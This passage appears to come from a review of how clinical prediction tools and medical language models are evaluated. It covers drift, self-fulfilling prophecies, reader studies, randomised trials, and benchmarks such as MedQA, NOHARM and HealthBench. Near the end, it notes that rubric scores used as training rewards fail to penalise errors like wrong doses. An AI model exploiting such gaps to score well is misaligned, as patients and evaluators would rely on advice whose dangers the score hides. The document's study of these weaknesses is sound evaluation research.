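index = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

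If the share of patients arriving by ambulance rises from 30% to 50%, the population stability index is 0.17. One study classed values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change and anything higher as a large one. In its data, the index for the reason for the visit was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, including the early ones, when the model still performed well. A changed input is therefore a reason to check outcomes, but it doesn't prove that the model has failed. Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that monitoring inputs can also miss a change that matters to patients.

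Outcomes show directly whether the predicted risks are right, but they come late and there are few of them. The hospital with 150 sepsis cases a year has only about 38 a quarter, as in the Model A example, so a quarterly check of the O:E ratio could easily miss a 20% error. The hospital would do better to check inputs monthly and calibration once a year, with an extra check after a new scanner, a coding change or an epidemic. *TRIAGE* also advises monitoring subgroups, because stable overall results can hide drift in one of them. A small hospital would need several years of data to do this.

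### When the model changes the outcomes

Monitoring becomes much harder once clinicians act on the model's predictions. Suppose the model in the 1,000-patient example predicts a complication, and treating the 135 flagged patients prevents half of the 40 complications they would have had.

| | Before clinicians act on alerts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complications among flagged patients | 40 of 135 | 20 of 135 |
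| Complications among unflagged patients | 10 of 865 | 10 of 865 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| PPV | 30% | 15% |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The model is unchanged and 20 patients are better off, but every measure of its performance except the NPV has got worse. A more effective treatment would make the model look even worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* also notes that a lower AUC after a model comes into use can be a sign of benefit. Recalibrating the model to the new outcomes would be a mistake here, as it can be for heart risk equations when patients take statins.

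Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, review the usual remedies, each of which has a drawback.

| Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Hide the scores of randomly chosen patients and test the model on them | May deprive those patients of good care once staff rely on the model |
| Track patients' health instead of the model's performance | Health can change with the season or with other treatments, and may not improve if staff ignore the alerts |
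| Add treatment to the model as an input | Treated patients are often sicker, so the model may learn that treatment raises risk |

One proposed correction is to estimate how many events the alerts prevented and add them back. In the example, the share of patients treated rises by 13.5 percentage points, and treatment lowers a flagged patient's risk by about 15 points on average. Multiplying the two gives about 2 points, or 20 prevented complications per 1,000 patients. Adding these to the 20 complications that occurred among the 135 flagged patients brings the PPV back to 30%.

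In their simulations, a 16-point rise in the treatment rate made sensitivity look about 40% lower than it was and PPV about 65% lower, and the correction recovered the true values closely. But the simulations supplied the treatment's effect in the patients who get it, which a hospital has to estimate. Estimates from hospital records can be badly wrong if sicker patients are more likely to be treated, and nobody can verify that the analysis has accounted for every such difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes that the model influences clinicians only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet work for a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

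## Testing whether clinicians decide better and patients fare better

All the checks so far have scored the model's output. Patients gain only if a clinician sees that output, acts differently because of it, and the change helps. Net benefit, which is estimated before any trial, assumes that all three happen.

A model can pass every check on past records without improving care. Clinicians may not use it, as happened with many British doctors and an AI stethoscope described below. They may also already know what it predicts. In *Do Customized Electronic Health Records Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians*, Shimabukuro, Kangelaris and colleagues compared a hospital's own sepsis alert with Epic's. The hospital's alert seemed timelier and more accurate, yet it did not speed up antibiotic orders, and for 1,597 of 7,084 patients it came after the antibiotics. In other cases, a hospital may be unable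 to act on a warning any sooner. Clinicians may also follow the model when it is wrong, which can leave patients worse off than if there were no model.

### How an accurate model can harm patients

Clinicians can also do harm by following an accurate model. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, using the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a medical centre reserves it for the patients most likely to survive six months, which its model predicts from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from them, even though their tumours respond better to it.

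Suppose the centre has 1,000 such patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones (the numbers are invented). When everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of those with slow-growing tumours survived six months, as did 40% of those with fast-growing ones. The model predicts exactly these figures. The centre then gives radiotherapy only to patients with a predicted survival above 50%.

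| | Survivors, 500 slow-growing | Survivors, 500 fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has radiotherapy | 300 | 200 | 0.60 |
| Only patients above 50% have it | 300 | 100 | 0.71 |

Radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing tumours in this example, so those patients survive as often as before. Without it, only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive, and 100 more people die. The AUC rises because the model had ranked the patients with fast-growing tumours lower and they now do even worse. As with Tests A and B, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which rises from (300/500 + 300/500)/2 = 0.60 to (300/400 + 400/600)/2 ≈ 0.71. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

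The proof covers a simple setting in which the predictor has two values, dividing patients into two groups. The centre used to treat everyone or no one, and now uses the model's threshold to treat only one group. The mix of patients stays the same. If the centre treats only the group expected to do well, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC cannot fall, whatever it was on the old records. Whether a change in the AUC means harm then depends on whether the centre previously treated everyone or no one.

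| Who gets treatment under the model | Before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients expected to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients expected to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The complication example in the previous section, where the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.86 while 20 patients were spared, resembles the last row. Few hospitals can find their own case in the table, because doctors usually treated some patients and not others before they had the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that situation to later work. Their simulations show that harmful cases can arise without extreme assumptions about the treatment, and that the AUC can rise by more than 0.1 in these cases.

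A calibration check would have revealed the change, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. The same researchers prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or they changed treatment only where it has no effect. Recalibrating the model would be the wrong response in the radiotherapy example, because a new prediction of 20% would make withholding treatment seem even more reasonable.

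Doctors do use predictions to decide whom not to treat. Scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook a treatment that doctors expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If ECMO improved enough to save these patients, nobody would find out, because none of these patients would receive it.

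### When treatment hides the outcome

After a cardiac arrest, many resuscitated patients remain in a coma, and doctors and families have to decide whether to continue life support. If they stop, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients from one centre. For 1,429 of them, the outcome that matters is unknown because doctors limited treatment or something else, such as organ failure, intervened first. Counting all of these patients as failures to recover, as earlier researchers did, largely trains a model to predict when doctors limit treatment. Leaving them out is also misleading, because 68% of the other 1,068 patients recovered.

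In earlier research, three to five experts read each of the 1,429 records and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues trained neural networks that gave these estimates different weights. The networks that used the estimates also gave more weight to known poor outcomes.

| Weight on experts' estimates | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from the experts, unknown outcomes |
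|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three networks have the same AUC. But the first gives patients with unknown outcomes a far better chance of recovery than the experts did. On known outcomes, the other two have worse Brier scores than the 0.218 a model would get by giving everyone a 68% chance. Doctors treat a 1% or so chance of recovery as an important threshold, so these differences could decide whether life support continues. No analysis of the old records can settle which network is right. The experts' estimates are guesses too, and the experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to stop treatment.

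### Reader studies

Research on how clinicians use a model often begins with a reader study, in which they judge stored cases with and without the model's advice. Such a study can show whether the advice changes their judgement, and in which direction. It cannot show what happens to patients, because the clinicians' answers don't affect anyone's care. Researchers also often include far more disease, or far more wrong advice, than a clinic would see.

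*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of clinicians working with AI, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard risk categories, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct without a wrong suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
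|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong. If wrong advice lowers a clinician's accuracy by 60 points and right advice raises it by 10, the model has to be right in six cases out of seven for the clinician's average accuracy to stay the same. In the experiment, 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a good mammography system would produce, so the result shows that radiologists can be misled but not how often they are in practice.

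Clinicians can also miss disease because an AI failed to flag it. Sánchez reports a study of ten British breast-screening readers and 60 examinations. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found much less harm in a randomised crossover study, where pathologists worked both with and without a model. Pathologists replaced a correct diagnosis with the model's wrong one in 12 readings, or 0.2%. In another 81 readings, their final diagnosis matched the model's mistake, but they had also been wrong without it. The 0.2% is low partly because a good model seldom gives wrong advice, so it doesn't show how pathologists behave when the advice is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, time pressure did not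 make over-reliance more frequent but seemed to make its consequences worse.

Explaining the model's reasoning is a popular remedy, but it failed in one randomised experiment. Clinicians judged the cause of respiratory failure in written cases, some with advice from a deliberately biased model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but the clinicians' accuracy still did not recover.

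Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and disregard good advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Members of the public who consult chatbots also do worse than the chatbots alone. In a more encouraging 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. They were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

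Averages like these can hide large gains and losses that cancel out. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the model's advice and the final decision, so that researchers can count corrections and new mistakes separately.

### First use on real patients

The next step is a small live evaluation, which checks whether the tool works when its intended users operate it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes one in which 20 operators each scanned the same five patients with an ultrasound machine that included AI. Their recommendations on whether to take a biopsy were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's output and 69.2% after. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% (two of five patients) to 100%, depending on which operator did the scanning.

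Reader studies cannot find problems caused by how the operator scans, because every reader sees the same stored image. In a live scan, the operator chooses the angle, pressure and region, which determine the image the model receives. A live evaluation can also show how long the tool takes and how often staff override it. It includes too few patients to show an effect on health, and five patients are too few even to estimate accuracy.

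### Before-and-after studies

A hospital that has started using a tool can compare patients treated before and after the change. This comparison costs little, includes every patient, and measures outcomes that patients care about. But it can't separate the tool's effects from those of anything else that changed at the same time.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 study of Epic's sepsis model, covered 101,138 hospital encounters in one health system. Clinicians could not see the model's output during the first 86,884 encounters (June 2023 to August 2024) but could during the last 14,254 (late August to late December 2024). The researchers also trained models on data from the first period to estimate what would have happened to the later patients without the alert.

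| | Expected without the alert | Observed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Long stay | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Received antibiotics | 47.0% | 43.5% |

They conclude that the results support the model's safety and effectiveness, but the effect is too large to take at face value. A fall in hospital mortality from 1.82% to 1.21% means about 87 fewer deaths than expected, or a third of all deaths in the hospital. Sepsis contributes to roughly a third of hospital deaths, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly all the deaths involving sepsis.

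Other factors could explain the result. The first period included a whole winter, while the second ended in December. Recorded sepsis also became less common, which a sepsis alert would not obviously cause. The expected figures come from prediction models applied to later patients, and such models often overestimate deaths, as EuroSCORE did in heart surgery. The alert may well have helped, but the study cannot show by how much.

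Longer study periods make the problem worse. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* compared patients from 2011 to 2019 with patients from 2019 to 2024 and found that admissions to intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4%. The researchers adjusted for trends, but many other things change in a hospital over 13 years.

Before-and-after studies can still reveal possible harms that other designs would miss. Sánchez describes one at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy. Doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. They may have lost some skill or vigilance, though the patients may also have differed. A trial that compares colonoscopy with and without AI would not measure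 such a loss. These trials show clear gains in detection while the AI is on, for example from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients.

### Randomised trials

Randomisation means the two groups differ only by chance and in whether the tool is used. The strongest result so far comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

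Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The first row of the table comes from an earlier report of the trial, which Sánchez summarises.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
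|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse, defined as at most 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI met the limit narrowly. The interval also includes 1, meaning no difference, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

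Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) with AI. About two thirds of the gain in sensitivity would remain even if interval cancers had not fallen, because screening found more cancers. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared later. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at the next round, and some might never have caused trouble. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes the fact that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive as a sign of genuine benefit. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

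A trial can also show that a working tool makes no difference. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, a 2026 trial by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays from five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. The median time to diagnosis for the 558 people with lung cancer was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritisation.

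With the software, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to UCLH (2026), the hospital trust that led the trial. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting," said Woznitza, who blamed the wait for scans, clinics and meetings. Even if all the time saved had shortened the wait for a diagnosis, patients would have been diagnosed only about half a day sooner, out of 46 days. The trial did not test whether AI helps radiologists notice cancers, because radiologists had the AI's findings in both groups.

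Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*, randomly gave the AI stethoscope to 96 of 205 British general practices. This is a cluster trial, which randomises whole practices or clinicians instead of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this design the best way to test whether a prediction model is safe to use. After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the practices with the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02).

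Doctors had used the AI stethoscope for 12,725 examinations among 702,000 registered patients, fewer than 2 per 100 patients. Even if it had doubled the detection rate in the patients examined, total detections would have risen by only about 2%, unless those patients were at much higher risk than the rest. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, one of the researchers told Medcalf that the stethoscope added extra steps and did not fit well with the practices' record systems.

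The researchers also compared patients examined with the stethoscope to similar patients in the control practices, and found 2.3 times as many heart failure diagnoses among the examined patients. Months earlier, the press had reported a doubling of diagnoses based on this comparison. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that the comparison is no longer randomised and covered only about half of the examined patients. Doctors presumably used the device on patients whose hearts they were already worried about, and who would have had more diagnoses anyway.

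Sepsis alerts have also been tested in small randomised trials, and the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* includes two of them. In one, 598 emergency patients with sepsis received either usual care or care with an alert that also went to a pharmacist. The alert cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In a Thai trial, an alert from a model with an AUC of 0.93 cut it from 50 minutes to 46. The first trial appears to be the one described in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. That trial used Epic's model, whose first version had a pooled AUC of 0.65 across hospitals. The Thai hospital already gave antibiotics quickly and had less time to save, but the comparison suggests that who receives an alert, and how slow care was before it, can matter more than the AUC.

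### Whether every tool needs a trial

The main argument for trials is that other evidence often misleads. The stethoscope looked twice as good as usual care until the researchers compared the groups they had randomised. A model can also perform well on past records, even those from other hospitals, and still cause the kind of harm described in the radiotherapy example.

The first argument against randomised trials is their size. If an alert reduced deaths among patients with sepsis from 20% to 16%, a trial would need about 2,900 patients with sepsis for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small hospital with 150 cases a year would take 19 years to reach that number. The MASAI trial of AI in breast screening took nearly five years, from enrolling its first women in April 2021 to publishing its final results in January 2026. Meanwhile, as the European panel notes, studies without randomisation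 had also found higher cancer detection with AI, with increases of 17% and 18%, compared with 29% in MASAI.

Cost is a weaker objection to trials of software than to trials of drugs. In the chest X-ray trial, researchers only had to switch a feature on for some days and off for others, and the stethoscope trial took its outcomes from existing health records. Hospitals that plan to introduce a tool in stages can choose at random which wards go first. Trials are most needed when a prediction is used to decide who is denied treatment, because the usual measures can then improve while patients get worse.

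Software updates are harder to evaluate. MASAI tested version 1.7 of its software, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with the newer version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers the two were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. Repeating a five-year trial for each version would be impractical, and such a comparison is a reasonable substitute when the software keeps the same role. But it cannot show whether radiologists would trust the newer version more and check its advice less.

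## Evaluating language models that answer medical questions

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT answers a medical question in sentences, usually without a risk estimate, so evaluators have no threshold to vary and cannot draw a ROC curve. In their announcements, developers have instead reported accuracy on medical exams.

### Exam scores near the ceiling

The usual test is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The pass mark is about 60%. According to *From Small to Large* (2026), the best score on MedQA's American questions was 60.2% in 2022. GPT-4 reached 86.1% in 2023, and the best of 14 models tested in 2026 reached 94.7%. Ten of the 14 beat GPT-4's score, including one with only 9 billion parameters.

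The best models now score so close to the maximum that the exam no longer separates good models from better ones. In April, Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) still ranked OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, first with 96.5%, less than 0.2 points ahead of GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vals AI has stopped running the exam on new models.

Scores on other exams are also high. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that three models a hospital can run on its own computers scored 89% to 92% on five years of Japanese licensing exams when they reasoned before answering. On a Polish specialist exam in anaesthesiology, five models scored between 82% and 93% (*Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*). Progress has been slower on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, where the best score was 81.2% in 2023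 and is now 81.6%.

Like any accuracy figure, an exam score counts a harmless mistake the same as a fatal one. Exam questions also come with all the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, which patients do not supply. *KlinikeBench* (2026) gives 31 models four scores each on 333 clinical tasks. Claude Opus 5.5's highest score was 91% and its lowest was 29%, while GPT-6 Astra's were 88% and 24%.

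### Counting harm instead of right answers

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that scores medical advice by the harm it could do. The 2026 version works like this:

1. The researchers started from 100 real cases in which a general doctor had written to a Stanford specialist for advice. They altered details so that nobody could identify the patients.
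2. Eight language models proposed things a doctor might do in each case, whether sensible or not. After the researchers had merged duplicates, 4,249 actions remained, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic.
3. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, a 1 means that taking it could, and 4 to 6 means that the choice is debatable.
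4. The model under test writes its advice as ordinary text. Another language model then checks which of the rated actions the advice contains.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wants to continue treatment with it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving her a steroid and antihistamines, then infusing the next dose more slowly.

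Advice from 20 language models and four search-based tools made for clinicians could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinicians' tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a multiple-choice exam cannot detect because the correct answer is always among the options.

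These rates assume that a doctor follows the advice exactly and adds nothing, so they don't estimate how many patients would be hurt. The grader was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the advice implied it without stating it.

The main score is a version of F1 in which mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Leaving out one action rated severe therefore counts as much as leaving out three rated moderate. This is better than counting all errors equally, but Wu and colleagues picked the weights because they gave a stable ranking of the models. Nobody asked clinicians whether a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, a kind of judgement that net benefit requires before scoring.

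The benchmark also tests sensitivity to wording. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases, but scores fell less for the clinicians' tools than for the general models.

### When members of the public ask the questions

A model that can answer a medical question correctly may still fail to help the person asking it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. The paper came out in February 2026, but they collected the data between August and October 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+.

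Each participant read descriptions of everyday medical situations and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used one of the models. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a website they trusted. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

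| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Participant then named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 65% | 49% | 56% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

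Participants with a language model were no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the participants with a model named one, about 47% of the control group did.

The table shows performance dropping at two stages. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition 26 percentage points less often when talking to a person than when given the full description. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the first message left out important symptoms. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models had mentioned one in conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and participants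 were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

Small differences in wording could lead to dangerous advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The gap between model and participant may be somewhat exaggerated, because an answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition. This scoring favours long lists, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. They were also acting out a scenario, without a real patient's worry or symptoms.

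Neither of the two tests without human participants would have predicted the result. Models sometimes scored above 80% on MedQA questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When a language model played the patient, the results were better than those of real people and at best weakly related to how real people did in each scenario.

Whether the models of 2026 would help the public more is uncertain, but newer experiments still find that people and models lose something in conversation. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues had 101 American doctors write plans for the cases in their benchmark. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 did better than doctors without AI, yet still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and they left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested,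 they would have outscored both themselves and the model. (That is partly a result of the scoring, which rewards a complete plan more than a short one.)

Models are also weaker at interviewing patients than at answering questions. In *MentalHospital* (2026), 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. On objective measures of competence, the strongest medical model scored 27 points below the trainees and 37 below the experts. The best language models scored higher than the experts on expressed empathy.

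### HealthBench and its successor

Open-ended answers need a marking scheme. The most widely used is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria for a good reply. In total, 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth positive or negative points, and a model's score on a conversation is the points it earns divided by the positive points available.

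Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever. The criteria might be these:

| Criterion | Points | Met by the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get the baby seen urgently | +10 | Yes |
| Asks how the baby is feeding | +5 | No |
| Uses plain language | +5 | Yes |
| Suggests waiting until tomorrow | −8 | No |

The reply scores 15 out of 20, or 75%. The points let doctors weight each mistake by how much it matters, which exam accuracy does not. But the average over 5,000 conversations can still hide dangerous replies. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), models' worst-case performance was a third lower than their average, and they did not reliably handle emergencies or ask for missing information.

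OpenAI's successor, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), covers work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: advice on a patient, paperwork and research. Three or more doctors settled the scoring criteria for each conversation. The researchers deliberately included more conversations that were difficult for OpenAI's recent models, and in about a third of the examples doctors were trying to make the model fail. Doctors in the relevant specialty answered every question, with unlimited time and access to the web. GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians, outscored the doctors and all the other models.

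That result needs some caution, because OpenAI wrote the benchmark and GPT-5.4 was also the grader, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). But choosing conversations that OpenAI's models did poorly on should favour its competitors.

### Errors that the marking scheme does not mention

If the reply about the baby had also recommended ten times the safe dose of paracetamol, its score would still be 75%, because none of the four criteria covers dosage.

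In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 model, had another model plant a single error in each, and scored both versions with the benchmark's own criteria. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. Twelve clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

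The most common outcome was the same score for both versions. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results with an AUC that compares each original only with its own altered copy. This AUC was 0.60 on HealthBench, which has 11 criteria per question, and close to 0.5, or chance, on HealthBench Professional, which has about two. Wrong doses and wrong cut-offs were among the errors the criteria missed most often, though the clinicians agreed that these mattered.

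The first remedy, adding a criterion for each kind of error, caught 91% of the invented studies, but it also flagged real ones, especially those published after the grader's training. The second, checking each claim against a web search, caught about 78% of the errors that the criteria had missed. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, but nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

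A high HealthBench score therefore shows that a reply contains what doctors expected to see, but it is weak evidence that the reply contains nothing dangerous. This flaw also matters for training, because developers have begun to use such scores as rewards, and the scores do not penalize errors that no criterion covers.

### Grading by another model

Paying doctors to grade every reply from every new model is too expensive, so language models do the grading. Published checks of these graders seem to conflict. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different model graders barely agreed with one another (0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But in *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, three graders gave average scores within 3% of each other and agreed with doctors about as well as they did with one another.

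The likely explanation is that deciding whether a reply tells the parent to get the baby seen is much easier than marking the whole reply out of ten. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the two approaches on the same cases. Grading by specific criteria correlated with doctors' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for overall grading.

Given specific criteria, graders agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. On HealthBench, the original grader's agreement with doctors was 0.71 (the average of the F1 scores for criteria a reply met and criteria it did not), and *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) notes that this was close to the agreement between doctors. Doctors often disagree, so this is a modest standard. The agreement score also covers only the listed criteria, so even a perfect grader would have missed the overdose.

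Scores from different graders are not comparable. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that its grader was more lenient than OpenAI's on some types of criteria, so no single correction could convert one set of scores into the other. All nine graders tested for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, were stricter than the doctors.

Graders might also favour models from their own developer. Wu and colleagues checked for this by switching graders, which is easy to do for any benchmark. OpenAI's models still performed best when Claude and Gemini models graded the answers.

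### Comparing confidence with correctness

Researchers can check a language model's calibration as they would a risk prediction model's, once each answer has a confidence attached. They can prompt the model to include one, such as "90% sure", or they can ask the same question 20 times, group the replies that mean the same thing, and use the share that give the most common answer. They then compare confidence with the share of right answers, and can summarise the gaps as an expected calibration error.

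Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, an accuracy of 90%. The first gives a confidence of 99% for every answer. The second gives 98% for 800 answers, of which 784 are right, and 58% for the other 200, of which 116 are right. A clinician who double-checks the second model's 200 low-confidence answers will see 84 of its 100 mistakes. The first model's confidence is the same for every answer, so the clinician would have to check them all.

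Repeated sampling measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. In the version of Bean's experiment with simulated patients, each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario was run ten times. In 26 of them, the choice of care was right every time or wrong every time. Since overall accuracy was 57%, at least ten combinations must have been wrong all ten times.

### Rewarding a model for declining or asking

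An ordinary exam gives no points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know", so a model that guesses can only gain. The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If a wrong answer loses *k* = 3 points and a right one earns 1, a model should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, while another declines 15 and gets 82 of the other 85 right. The first has the higher exam accuracy, 90% to 82%, but the second scores more points, 73 to 60. The penalty acts like a decision threshold, so it should also depend on how bad a wrong answer is. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* takes a simpler approach and gives a tenth of the total score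 to not making things up.

When answering a medical question, a model should often ask for more information first. Researchers can test this by removing a decisive fact from a case, such as a pregnancy, and checking whether the model asks about it before recommending a drug. In Bean's sample, 16 first messages were incomplete, which suggests that users often leave out information.

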